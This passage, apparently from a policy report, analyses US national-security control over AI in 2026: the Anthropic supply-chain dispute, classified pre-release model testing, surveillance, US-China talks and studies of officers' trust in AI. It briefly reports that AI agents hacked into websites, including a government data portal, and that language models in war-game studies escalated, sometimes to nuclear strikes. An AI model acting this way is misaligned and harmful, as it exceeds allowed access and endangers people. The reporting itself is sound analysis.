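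In June, Trump made a further threat in NSPM-11, which orders agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy. That policy includes making sure no supplier can disable the government's AI. The phrase "pattern of conduct" is vague enough to make a cautious company avoid arguing with the government.

Competition also makes it hard for suppliers to insist on limits, because the Pentagon needs only one of them to give way. If each of eight companies independently had a 70 per cent chance of insisting on an exclusion, the chance that all eight would insist would be only about 6 per cent. In practice the companies watch each other, so one refusal might encourage others, but the punishment of Anthropic probably discouraged them.

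### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The FASCSA exclusion and Lin's injunction against the other measures both remain in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only once. Contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work must be ready to remove it on a contracting officer's written instruction.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court appears not to have decided by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is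 Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the two courts on motive gives the judges another reason to rehear this one.

Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although it had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the government have moved closer to the company. Since 1 December, vetted cyber teams across the US public sector have been able to use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds software flaws, on Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published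 how serious they were or how many have been fixed. In May, Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Officials can want a model for defence and distrust it for targeting without contradiction, but it is odd to check the government's code for weaknesses with a model from a suspected saboteur.

### How far one dispute can settle who sets limits

The judges disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses to allow certain uses of its product. Neither court decided whether Claude should be used to guide weapons or watch Americans, and neither required the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. Suppliers can still refuse, but the consequences depend on which court hears their case.

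Anthropic could afford to refuse. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts, yet it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. A drone-software firm with 40 staff and one military customer would probably have signed in January. Because Anthropic is so unusual, its refusal is weak evidence of how most suppliers behave.

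The dispute became public because the talks failed. If a company quietly won or dropped an exclusion, there would be no court file. Researchers would need the text of other suppliers' contracts to learn how common such limits are, and records of use to learn whether the limits changed anything. The California record contains no example of the Pentagon using Claude for either excluded purpose, but it does not show whether the exclusions prevented any such use.

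Congress could settle the underlying question by writing either exclusion into law. A statute would bind every supplier and every Secretary, which no contract can do.

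## How security officials shape civilian AI by other means

The "any lawful use" clause affects only companies that sell to the Pentagon. Security officials have several other ways to influence the AI that everyone else uses. They can help companies guard their models, test models before release, offer land for data centres, search data about people in their own country, and decide policy in small groups at the top of government. Public records show the legal basis for most of these activities but much less of what officials do.

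### Help with guarding models

In NSPM-11, President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence chiefs until 3 October 2026 to set up partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The main agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Officials may share intelligence about threats, work with a company's staff to attack its model and find weaknesses, and help vet employees. They may also help protect data centres and offer the kind of technical support that arms makers already receive.

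One threat they have in mind is distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the White House said in April that Chinese laboratories were sending millions of queries to American models to copy them. An intelligence agency might know who opened the accounts behind such queries, even if they look ordinary to the company receiving them. President Biden likewise told officials in 2024 to give developers timely cybersecurity and counter-intelligence information, according to ASIS International's *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector*.

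Help with vetting is more delicate. An agency could warn a company that an engineer is hiding a link to a foreign spy service, which the company would be unlikely to discover alone. But it could also advise against hiring a researcher because of where her parents live. The memorandum sets no criteria for vetting and provides no way to appeal, so she might never learn why she lost the job.

The partnerships rest on the president's authority over his own agencies, so officials cannot force a company to join. But a supplier that depends on government contracts may not feel free to decline, given NSPM-11's threat to end those contracts. No agency appears to have named a partner by early December 2026, two months after the deadline. The programme may be late, or the partners may prefer not to disclose that they work with the NSA.

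### Tests before release

Biden's 2024 memorandum put a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, in charge of voluntary and unclassified tests of frontier models, as Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes. Trump gave the security agencies the larger role in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out the following procedure:

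1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. Commerce is only consulted.
2. A developer may ask whether its model is above the threshold, and the NSA's director decides.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
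4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

The Treasury is involved in AI security because of banks. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, its flaw-finding model.

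Trump's order could have gone further. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models, but the signed order expressly does not authorise licensing. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final figure was 30 days, much closer to what those officials wanted.

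In the clearest case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers tested or whether they asked OpenAI to change anything. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had finished the testing framework by 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date. The framework was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor a developer has to release a result or disclose that a review took place.

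The benchmark also covers only cyber skills, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not count as a "covered frontier model" under the order. The same week CBS News described the hidden framework, Anthropic reported shutting down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers could stay out, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That makes the scheme look less voluntary than its text suggests, because a developer thinking of skipping the review knows the government has taken a model out of use before.

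### Land and customers for data centres

Frontier models need data centres, which need land and a lot of electricity. In January Hegseth said that Trump had directed the Pentagon to build data centres on military land and to work with the Department of Energy on the resources to run them. Title 10 already let the services lease out land they do not currently need. NSPM-11 also ordered a computing "roadmap" by 3 September, which should include high-security facilities and a test range for AI. The range, at least, depends on Congress providing the money.

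Private investors are supposed to pay for much of the rest. Hegseth wants to draw on "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital", according to the Department of War. Defence contracts are small by comparison. If all eight suppliers on the classified networks had agreements as large as Anthropic's $200 million, the total would be $1.6 billion, or less than 1 per cent of $200 billion. The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to decide how much computing capacity the industry builds. It could have more influence on where companies build and how well they guard the sites.

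Defence demand also gives companies a reason to adapt their models to suit the armed forces. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. In his January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join it, and said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". A developer can meet that condition with a separate military version, as Anthropic did for most uses with Claude Gov, and leave the civilian product unchanged. A smaller company that can afford only one version might loosen its limits for civilian users too.

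A large data centre on a military base can strain the local supply of power and water. People who live nearby usually have less say over building on federal land than on private land.

### Searching data about people at home

The Constitution protects people in the United States against unreasonable searches, so the police normally need a warrant to read someone's messages. Intelligence agencies can obtain a lot of data about Americans without one. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collects the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages to and from Americans. In an article carried by Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says that the FBI can then search for and read the American side of a conversation without a warrant, and that people have very few ways of finding out whether this has happened to them.

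Agencies can also buy data. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought smartphone location data, including data from phones in the United States. It did not think it needed a warrant. Its analysts had received permission to search the American records five times in the previous two and a half years.

The need for permission probably helped keep the number of searches down to five. Analysts' time would also have limited what they could do with the results. A model that could profile a whole city, as Anthropic feared, would remove that limit.

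NSPM-11 forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* calls civil liberties "non-negotiable". But a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what other laws already forbid, so it would not stop an agency from buying location data and giving it to a model. The word "unauthorized" extends the ban slightly, to lawful searches that an analyst runs without permission, but a senior official who wants such a search can authorize it.

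EPIC objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to respect people's rights, unlike the 2024 framework that it cancelled. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the protections cover "U.S. persons", who include noncitizens. An engineer from India with permanent residence in Texas should have the same protection as her neighbours, but an official who read only the memorandum might think otherwise. Other passages refer to the Constitution more broadly, so the phrase may be careless drafting. The governance policy or the classified annex could have settled both points.

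### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. Companies evidently did not need the Pentagon's trust to sign, since Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude it as a supply-chain risk.

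Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator who oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The other members include Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Michael, who wrote the risk memo on Anthropic, now helps coordinate policy on the whole AI industry.

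The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027. It is supposed to consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high", as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports. That is close to Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater danger, and the report will probably reach a similar conclusion.

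On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it will coordinate criminal and civil cases about AI, act as the department's contact with Clayton's Force, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". It also absorbs a group that the department formed in January. *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, says that group's purpose is to challenge state AI laws. If Clayton's Force and the Justice Department work closely on this, an intelligence chief could have some influence over whether a state may regulate the AI that screens its residents' job applications.

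### The channel to Beijing

Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The best argument for the channel is that OpenAI has acknowledged its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A prompt call from Washington could help if Beijing believed it.

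In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Older channels have failed when relations were bad. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the two sides rarely used it after reviving it in 2023. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication more generally, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

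Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described covers far more than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. "Involved" is also weak, since it would cover an officer who approves a target every few seconds. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

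The talks also matter for civilian products. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they agree on common methods, companies may use tests that neither country's legislature has debated.

### Expertise and public say

Security agencies have knowledge that companies and civilian regulators lack. The NSA sees how foreign hackers work and can test a model against secret systems and against software flaws that it could not safely show a company. A published benchmark would reveal to an enemy which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) strongly criticises the scheme in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but grants that this is a reason for secrecy.

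She objects that the secrecy extends to everything else. When officials approve drugs or set rules for vehicle safety, they publish some of their criteria or take comments, and courts and journalists can later review the records. Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Hickok also writes that the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The NSA helps decide which outsiders get early access to models that find flaws in software. Because it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting such flaws, it has an interest in who gets access, though it may still choose well.

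The claim to competence also has weaknesses. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the new work.

Secrecy about the test questions is easier to defend than secrecy about the results. If the government announced that it had reviewed nine models and asked for changes to three, attackers would learn almost nothing, but voters would learn that the reviews happen and sometimes matter. Secrecy about domestic surveillance is the hardest to defend, because the people it affects are also the ones who are supposed to hold the government to account.

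| Route | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Security partnerships | The presidential memorandum, and anything a partner chooses to announce | The partners, the intelligence shared, the people rejected in vetting |
| Model testing | The executive order, and developers' own statements | The benchmark, the threshold, the results |
| Computing | Budget requests, leases, construction | What the secure sites run |
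| Domestic surveillance | Statutes, some court opinions, replies to senators | Most searches, and the classified annex |
| Top-level coordination | Announcements, and the Force's report if Trump publishes it | The advice behind it, and what leaders promise each other in private |

Computing is the easiest to trace, because someone has to fund and build a data centre and people nearby can see it. Almost all public information about partnerships and testing comes from the officials and companies involved, who can choose what to mention. Congress may soon be able to ask for more. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects them to investigate the AI companies' dealings over the past two years. From January, their committee chairs can subpoena the testing framework and the annex, although they may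 have to read the annex in private.

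## Surveys, experiments and war games with officers and officials

Laws, audits and court files show what institutions have decided about AI, but they seldom show how readily an individual officer trusts its output, which matters a great deal when a system suggests a target. Researchers have begun to measure this trust with surveys and experiments, and they have compared experts with language models in simulated crises. Most of the military participants were students at military schools.

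### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment measures how people weigh one consideration against another without asking them directly. A colonel who is asked whether she cares about civilian deaths will say yes, but her answer will reveal almost nothing about how she would weigh them against a faster victory. In a conjoint experiment, respondents read a description of something, such as a weapon, and rate it as a whole. The researcher has drawn each feature of the description at random. One officer might read about an autonomous drone that carries out strikes and saves 20 soldiers, and then about a ground system that gathers intelligence under human control.

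The features in each description are combined at random, so the descriptions that mention full autonomy are, on average, like the rest in every other way. If they get lower ratings, autonomy is the reason. Statisticians call the difference the "average marginal component effect". Among American officers in 2023, for example, trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human, so full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09.

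Random draws also produce some absurd combinations, such as a communications relay that kills civilians, and officers who see one may take the exercise less seriously.

### What war-college officers said they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, ran it in October 2023 and got usable answers from nearly 100 officers. Each rated nine descriptions, for more than 800 ratings in total. In a summary for West Point's Modern War Institute, he cautions that the officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the armed forces.

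The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. They rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 equals one step on the original scale. He varied nine features: where the system operates (on the ground, in the air or in space), its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, how many civilians die, how many soldiers it saves, how much it helps the mission, what regulations cover it, and which other country uses it. The table gives the main effects.

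| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths, instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence, instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| A high contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, and officers gave them more weight than the number of soldiers saved. In the earlier model of delay and failure, this means the officers counted at least some of the loss to foreigners. One respondent would distrust a system that killed 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but was "willing to accept civilian casualties if it saves at least as many US soldiers". That sets a limit of one civilian per soldier saved, though other officers may well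 have had different limits in mind.

Another respondent wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. A system that only just met that standard could pick almost 50 wrong targets out of 1,000. The combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by 0.12.

Officers rated systems under international and American regulation almost equally (0.67 and 0.66), so although Lushenko stresses the effect of international regulation, they seem to want regulation but not to mind much whether it is international or American. Lushenko suggests that broad oversight may also help to share the blame when a system kills civilians. Officers who favoured congressional approval for AI trusted it somewhat more, though the statistical evidence is weak.

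Whether China, Russia or an ally also used the technology made no clear difference to these officers' trust in it, although rivalry may lead a Secretary to buy AI.

Most of the averages Lushenko reports lie between 0.58 and 0.70, above the neutral point of 0.5, which suggests a milder attitude than the scepticism he sees in his results. Even fully autonomous systems stayed above neutral. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust to 0.47, only slightly below neutral.

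The ratings may not measure trust alone. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but a system can work reliably and still kill many civilians, so officers who gave it lower ratings were probably also expressing disapproval. They also knew the death toll before they answered, whereas a commander has to decide without knowing it. Although the article is about AI in strategic decisions, the officers rated a technology that the Army was using in a war already under way. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, which may be right, but the survey does not test it. The survey also had no civilian group, so it cannot show whether officers and civilian leaders differ as Feaver and Gelpi's work would predict.

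In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system if it contributed the most to the mission. This could be a difference between generations, or between people who have served for decades and people who have not served at all. Surveying the same cadets again when they are majors would help separate the two explanations.

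### Wrong advice about an aeroplane

Officers may trust AI more or less than they say they do, so an experiment that lets them make mistakes is better evidence than their own accounts. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It tested for automation bias, which is deferring too much to a machine, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's good advice.

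Participants saw pictures of military aircraft and had to decide whether each one belonged to their own side or to the enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right.
2. In ten further rounds they had either 10 or 7 seconds, and the picture partly or wholly hid some of the features.
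3. They gave a first answer.
4. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing.

The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the picture for themselves. Across these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and skill in the practice rounds.

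Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing, against 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The "tested" adviser was just as likely to be wrong, so the label was worthless within the experiment. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to it as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary life. Officers in the field usually can't check such a label either, and the Pentagon has cut the independent staff who could.

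Kahn and colleagues think that education probably explains the cadets' better results. Everyone at West Point learns about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and the cadets' scores for knowledge of AI were nearly twice the public's. The cadets were keen on AI's benefits but doubted its accuracy. Those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, whereas among the public, those who agreed were ahead by about 27 points.

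Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that training made the difference. They did not test the same cadets before and after training, so the experiment does not fully support Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz told the publication that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

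The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to military education. The public took the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it in 2025. The public came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets but only 43 per cent of the public. Most importantly, cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from any source. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

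The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The cadets' total is 516, close to the 524 or so easy rounds in which they would be expected to receive AI advice of any kind (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four rounds out of nine). If the total does include every such round, many of the "rejections" were cases in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of a machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

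### People who know a little about AI

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment with the same aircraft task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied whether people who understand AI rely on it more or less than others do. They tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

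People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after seeing the algorithm's answer. They had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

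The advice was often right, so participants were sometimes right to change their answers. Knowing more about AI also seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly when practising, about half of the changes were correct for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot.

This matters for a force that gives many people access to AI quickly, as the Marine Corps has done with Maven accounts. If the same curve applies to Marines, a short introductory course could leave new users more inclined to rely on the software than no course at all. The remedy would be a longer course with plenty of practice on cases where the software fails.

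Horowitz and Kahn also found that information about testing had little effect on people who already distrusted AI, but a much larger effect on people with above-average trust in it. A ministry that publishes good test results may therefore do little to persuade its sceptics.

In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could reasonably stand in for military personnel on this task because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Their later result from West Point counts against that. It also suggests that cadets may not be good stand-ins for colonels, who have more command experience and, in many cases, have been taught less about AI.

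### Officers outside the United States

Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. Of those invited, 69 per cent took part. These officers had served about ten to fifteen years. They strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as humans stayed involved in the decisions.

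In their comments, many said they did not want AI to make decisions that affect human lives. Some thought an AI's order would be as good as a human's when there was practically no alternative to the action, and one suggestion was that AI could command autonomous systems but not soldiers. Many would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if it came from a well-tested system whose workings they could understand.

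By autumn 2025 opinion had shifted, and most respondents wanted the forces to use AI as widely as possible because they thought limits would only give the adversary an advantage. Finland has a long border with Russia, and the officers gave Russia's use of AI as a main reason for Finland to have it. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority". But they had removed two of the most obvious reasons for saying no by telling respondents to assume that no law stood in the way and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

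The Finnish answers are consistent with Lushenko's finding that an adversary's use of AI did not change American officers' trust in it. Officers can want a tool because the enemy has one and still not trust it. They may also use it before anyone has given them a good reason to.

There is less evidence from other countries. Lushenko cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans in his own study, and Turunen and Keinonen cite a 2019 survey of Australian cadets, who also wanted humans involved. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) is based on interviews with British defence practitioners, lawyers and people leading the adoption of AI. It identifies legal accountability and the role of private companies as among the main difficulties of using AI in battlefield command. None of these studies surveyed Russian or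 Chinese officers, whose views would be at least as useful to an American planner.

### Experts and language models in crisis games

A war game gives players roles in an imaginary crisis and records what they decide. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 214 national-security experts, who played in teams, with language models that simulated such teams. Both faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive.

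The models' decisions also did not change significantly even when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious weakness if military staff use a model to rehearse a crisis. A planner who asked it to play a reckless foreign leader and then a cautious one might see much the same moves from both, and conclude that the leader's character hardly matters.

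*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had each of five models play eight imaginary countries against each other, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation later. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes them all as prone to sudden and even nuclear escalation. That is a little strong, because most of the increases between the start and end of a game were not statistically significant. The most dangerous choices were also rare, although even one unprovoked nuclear strike in many games would be too many for any defence ministry.

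These results come from 2024 models, which AI companies have since replaced several times. Those older models also differed a lot from one another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports a separate study in which a small version of Meta's Llama escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States. A ministry would have to repeat such tests for each model it buys and each role it wants the model to play.

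In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight language models play six roles in a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. The paper compares their actions with a database of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The leaders of those governments faced real consequences, unlike players in a game. But they also faced different crises from the one in the game, so a difference between a model's actions and a leader's could come from the situation rather than from how they make decisions.

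Human players who order a blockade in a war game do not face its real consequences, so they may be bolder than they would be in office. They may also be more careful if they know that colleagues are watching. The same caution applies to exercises about an AI emergency, including some run by RAND, an American research organisation. Such exercises are better at exposing gaps in a plan than at predicting what a president would order. Players might discover, for example, that nobody knows who at an AI company has the authority to shut down a model.

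### What senior officers say in public

Senior officers' speeches are weaker evidence than anonymous surveys, because the officers know their superiors will hear them. In May 2026, Adm. Frank Bradley of US Special Operations Command told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). His warning deserves some weight, since Hegseth was pressing for speed and Bradley had little to gain by sounding cautious. But Bradley did not rule out letting AI choose targets, so he, like the war-college officers, was arguing about the conditions for using it.

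Other leaders of the command talked mainly about paperwork. Sgt. Maj. Andrew Krogman, its senior enlisted member, saw AI taking over administrative tasks, and Melissa Johnson, its head of acquisition, wanted AI to enhance operators' judgment rather than replace it. When asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official instead described "functional battlefield tools" that find targets and speed up strikes. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that both descriptions are true.

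The two kinds of use can also overlap. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that during the Iran war his troops used AI "bots" to turn top-secret intelligence within seconds into a version classified only as secret, so that drone operators could see it. That is office work in a sense, but if a bot dropped a sentence saying that a source was unreliable, the operators would have no way of knowing.

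Officers also worry that enemies will use AI to deceive them. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports that a Special Operations leader gave this warning in August. Even an officer who trusts a well-tested system to the right degree could make a bad decision if an enemy has fed the system false information.

### Do officers trust machines too readily?

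The experiments so far give little evidence that officers are unusually prone to defer to a confident machine, as critics of military AI often expect them to do. The cadets did better than civilians of the same age, and the war-college officers attached conditions to their trust. Even so, in the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of them wrong, reviewers who accepted 8 per cent of the wrong ones would let four bad strikes go ahead, and reviewers who accepted 18 per cent, the public's rate, would allow nine.

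The real rate could be higher, because the aircraft task made it easier to resist bad advice. Participants had to answer before they got the AI's advice, whereas a tool that proposes targets shows its answer first. The AI was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has much less reason to check the next one than a cadet who has just caught two mistakes.

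Neither study reproduced fatigue or fear, which would probably make people's judgement worse. Procedures can also lead a careful reviewer into error, for instance by telling staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that this would be a failure of the organisation and not automation bias in an individual, though the harm to the people bombed would be the same. On the other hand, real targeting often involves several people, some with years of practice, and one of them may notice what a lone cadet would miss.

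Trusting a machine too little can kill people as well. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when crews of Patriot air-defence missiles relied on automated settings and two accidents killed three people. Telling officers to be more sceptical of machines would have made the Vincennes disaster more likely.

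A ministry could measure its own reviewers' habits much better than any university can. It could plant known mistakes in their ordinary work, as airport-security managers do with images of fake weapons, and count how many the reviewers catch. Engineers would have to make sure that no planted target could ever reach a weapon. The results would show how well reviewers judge the software's suggestions under real time pressure, which approval logs don't show. If the ministry also planted good suggestions, it could see whether reviewers were rejecting them.

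## What wartime use of AI shows about command decisions

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 and Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023 are the two best-documented cases of armed forces using AI to help choose targets on a large scale. Both militaries keep their approval records secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from officers who spoke anonymously, official statements, and investigators who studied satellite images, wreckage and lists of the dead.

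### How Maven produced a list of targets in Iran

US Central Command (Centcom), the combatant command for the Middle East, began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 and planned the attacks in the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). However, public demonstrations, interviews and company documents show the main steps in using it, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* brings together many of these sources.

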